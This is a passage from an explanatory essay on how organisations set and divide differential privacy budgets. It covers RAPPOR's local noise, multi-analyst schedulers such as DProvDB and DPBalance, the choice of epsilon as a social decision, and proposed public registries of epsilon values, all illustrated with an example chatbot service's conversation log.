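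If a browser reported every day with fresh noise each time, Google could average the noise away. If the browser instead stored its first noisy answer and repeated it, Google could use that answer to track the browser. In RAPPOR, the browser therefore keeps one noisy answer permanently and adds fresh noise to it for each report.

The noise hides rare items, as in other uses of the local model. Suppose ten million browsers each report whether a certain unwanted program is present. At ε = 1, the 95 percent error of the total is about ±6,000, so a program on 3,000 machines would go unnoticed. At ε = 4, the error falls to about ±850, low enough to detect the program, but each report could then multiply an observer's odds that the browser has the program by as much as 55. A monitor that looks for names it doesn't know in advance needs a higher detection threshold, because among thousands of candidate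 names some will look common by chance.

In this model the company still picks ε, but the user's own machine adds the noise. Outsiders can in principle inspect that step, and no committee can later quietly decide to publish a more accurate total from the exact records.

### Several teams drawing on one budget

Census users could only write in and ask for more accuracy. Inside a company, the people who want the figures often draw on the budget directly. If the example service lets anyone query its log until ε = 1 is gone, an outside researcher who asks first may leave the safety team with nothing. *DProvDB* (2023), a system for answering queries from several analysts, addresses this problem. It gives each analyst a privilege level and aims for proportional fairness, meaning that budgets are proportional to those levels. With a level of 4 for the safety team and 1 for the researcher, the team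 gets 0.8 of the budget and the researcher 0.2. This fairness guarantee holds once both have asked enough questions to use up their shares.

Multi-analyst differential privacy refines this by giving each analyst a separate ε, which bounds what that person's own answers reveal. If analysts share their answers, that bound is no longer enough, and the ε values normally add. The company can avoid this when the safety team and the researcher ask the same question. It gives the safety team a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, then adds more noise, of standard deviation 12, to that noisy count for the researcher, whose total noise has standard deviation 13. Because the researcher's count is post-processing of the safety team's, pooling the two reveals no more than the safety team's count alone.

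Teams with equal standing raise a question of incentives. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* assumes that a company can trust its own programmers to follow the rules, but notes that they still gain by asking for more ε than they need, since it makes their models more accurate. *DPBalance* (2024) is a scheduler for many analysts who train models on shared data, and its proofs cover four properties:

- Pareto efficiency: no other division would help one analyst without hurting another.
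- Sharing incentive: each analyst does at least as well as with a fixed equal slice.
- Envy-freeness: nobody would rather have someone else's allocation.
- A weak form of strategy-proofness, the property that analysts can't gain by misstating their needs.

The paper also proves that fairness and efficiency conflict under practical conditions, so a company has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. *DPack* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2022) puts efficiency first. That may be right for training models, but it suits safety metrics poorly, because a scheduler that fits in as many requests as possible will favour those that use little privacy budget, and the weapons count uses the most of the five. None of these systems determines whether an analyst's question deserves an answer, so someone has to assign the privilege levels.

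### Accuracy and privacy as a social choice

The economists John Abowd and Ian Schmutte argued in 2019 that setting the privacy budget is a choice for society, like deciding how much to spend on a public service. Abowd and colleagues applied the idea to the census, where the confidential records hold a finite amount of information that the Census Bureau has to divide among competing uses while limiting respondents' privacy loss.

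In the example service, with equal shares, doubling ε halves the error on each count but squares the factor by which a result can change an attacker's odds. As ε rises from 1 to 2 to 4, the error falls from ±15 to ±7.5 to ±3.7, and the factor grows from 2.7 to 7.4 to 55. The company should stop raising ε when the next gain in accuracy would benefit the people who rely on the figures no more than the added risk would harm the people in the log. No market price shows where that point is, because all readers share one published figure and all users share one ε, so nobody can buy their own level of accuracy or privacy.

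Estimating it would mean asking people, and it matters who gets asked. The census bureau invited comments on both confidentiality and accuracy, but it asked users of the data, who mostly have reasons to want a larger budget. The people who filled in the forms had no comparable way to comment. I expect the same imbalance at a chatbot company, where safety staff and researchers take part in the discussion without the chatbot's users.

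### Guidance and public registers

Official guidance leaves the choice open. NIST's March 2025 guidelines cover how to evaluate a guarantee, and *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) cites them for the point that ε alone is not very informative. The privacy unit, and whether noise is added centrally or on the device, can matter as much. In the cases above, the unit is a person for the census, an action for Facebook's table, and a conversation for Google's study of Gemini image conversations, so their totals can't be ranked against each other.

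A public register would at least make such choices visible. In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan urged organisations to publish their epsilons and proposed an "Epsilon Registry". Desfontaines keeps *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* on his blog, and its main part includes only projects that have published their parameters and privacy unit. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a fuller public registry. In September 2025, NIST released a draft plan to host it, with a public working group to check the entries, and took comments until December (*Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, 2025). *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) traces the plan back to the 2019 proposal.

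A register relies on organisations to contribute, and it records what they chose but not whether they chose well. Entries also need updating when those choices change, as when the census bureau halved its ρ. Still, a register would show what organisations have left unpublished. For the Gemini study, for example, Google has published the total ε, the δ and the privacy unit, but not the shares or the sampling rate.

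An entry for the example service would need to list the total budget of 1, the unit (a conversation), the period (a week) and the five shares. A reader could use these to calculate the error of each count and the yearly bound on privacy loss for a regular user.
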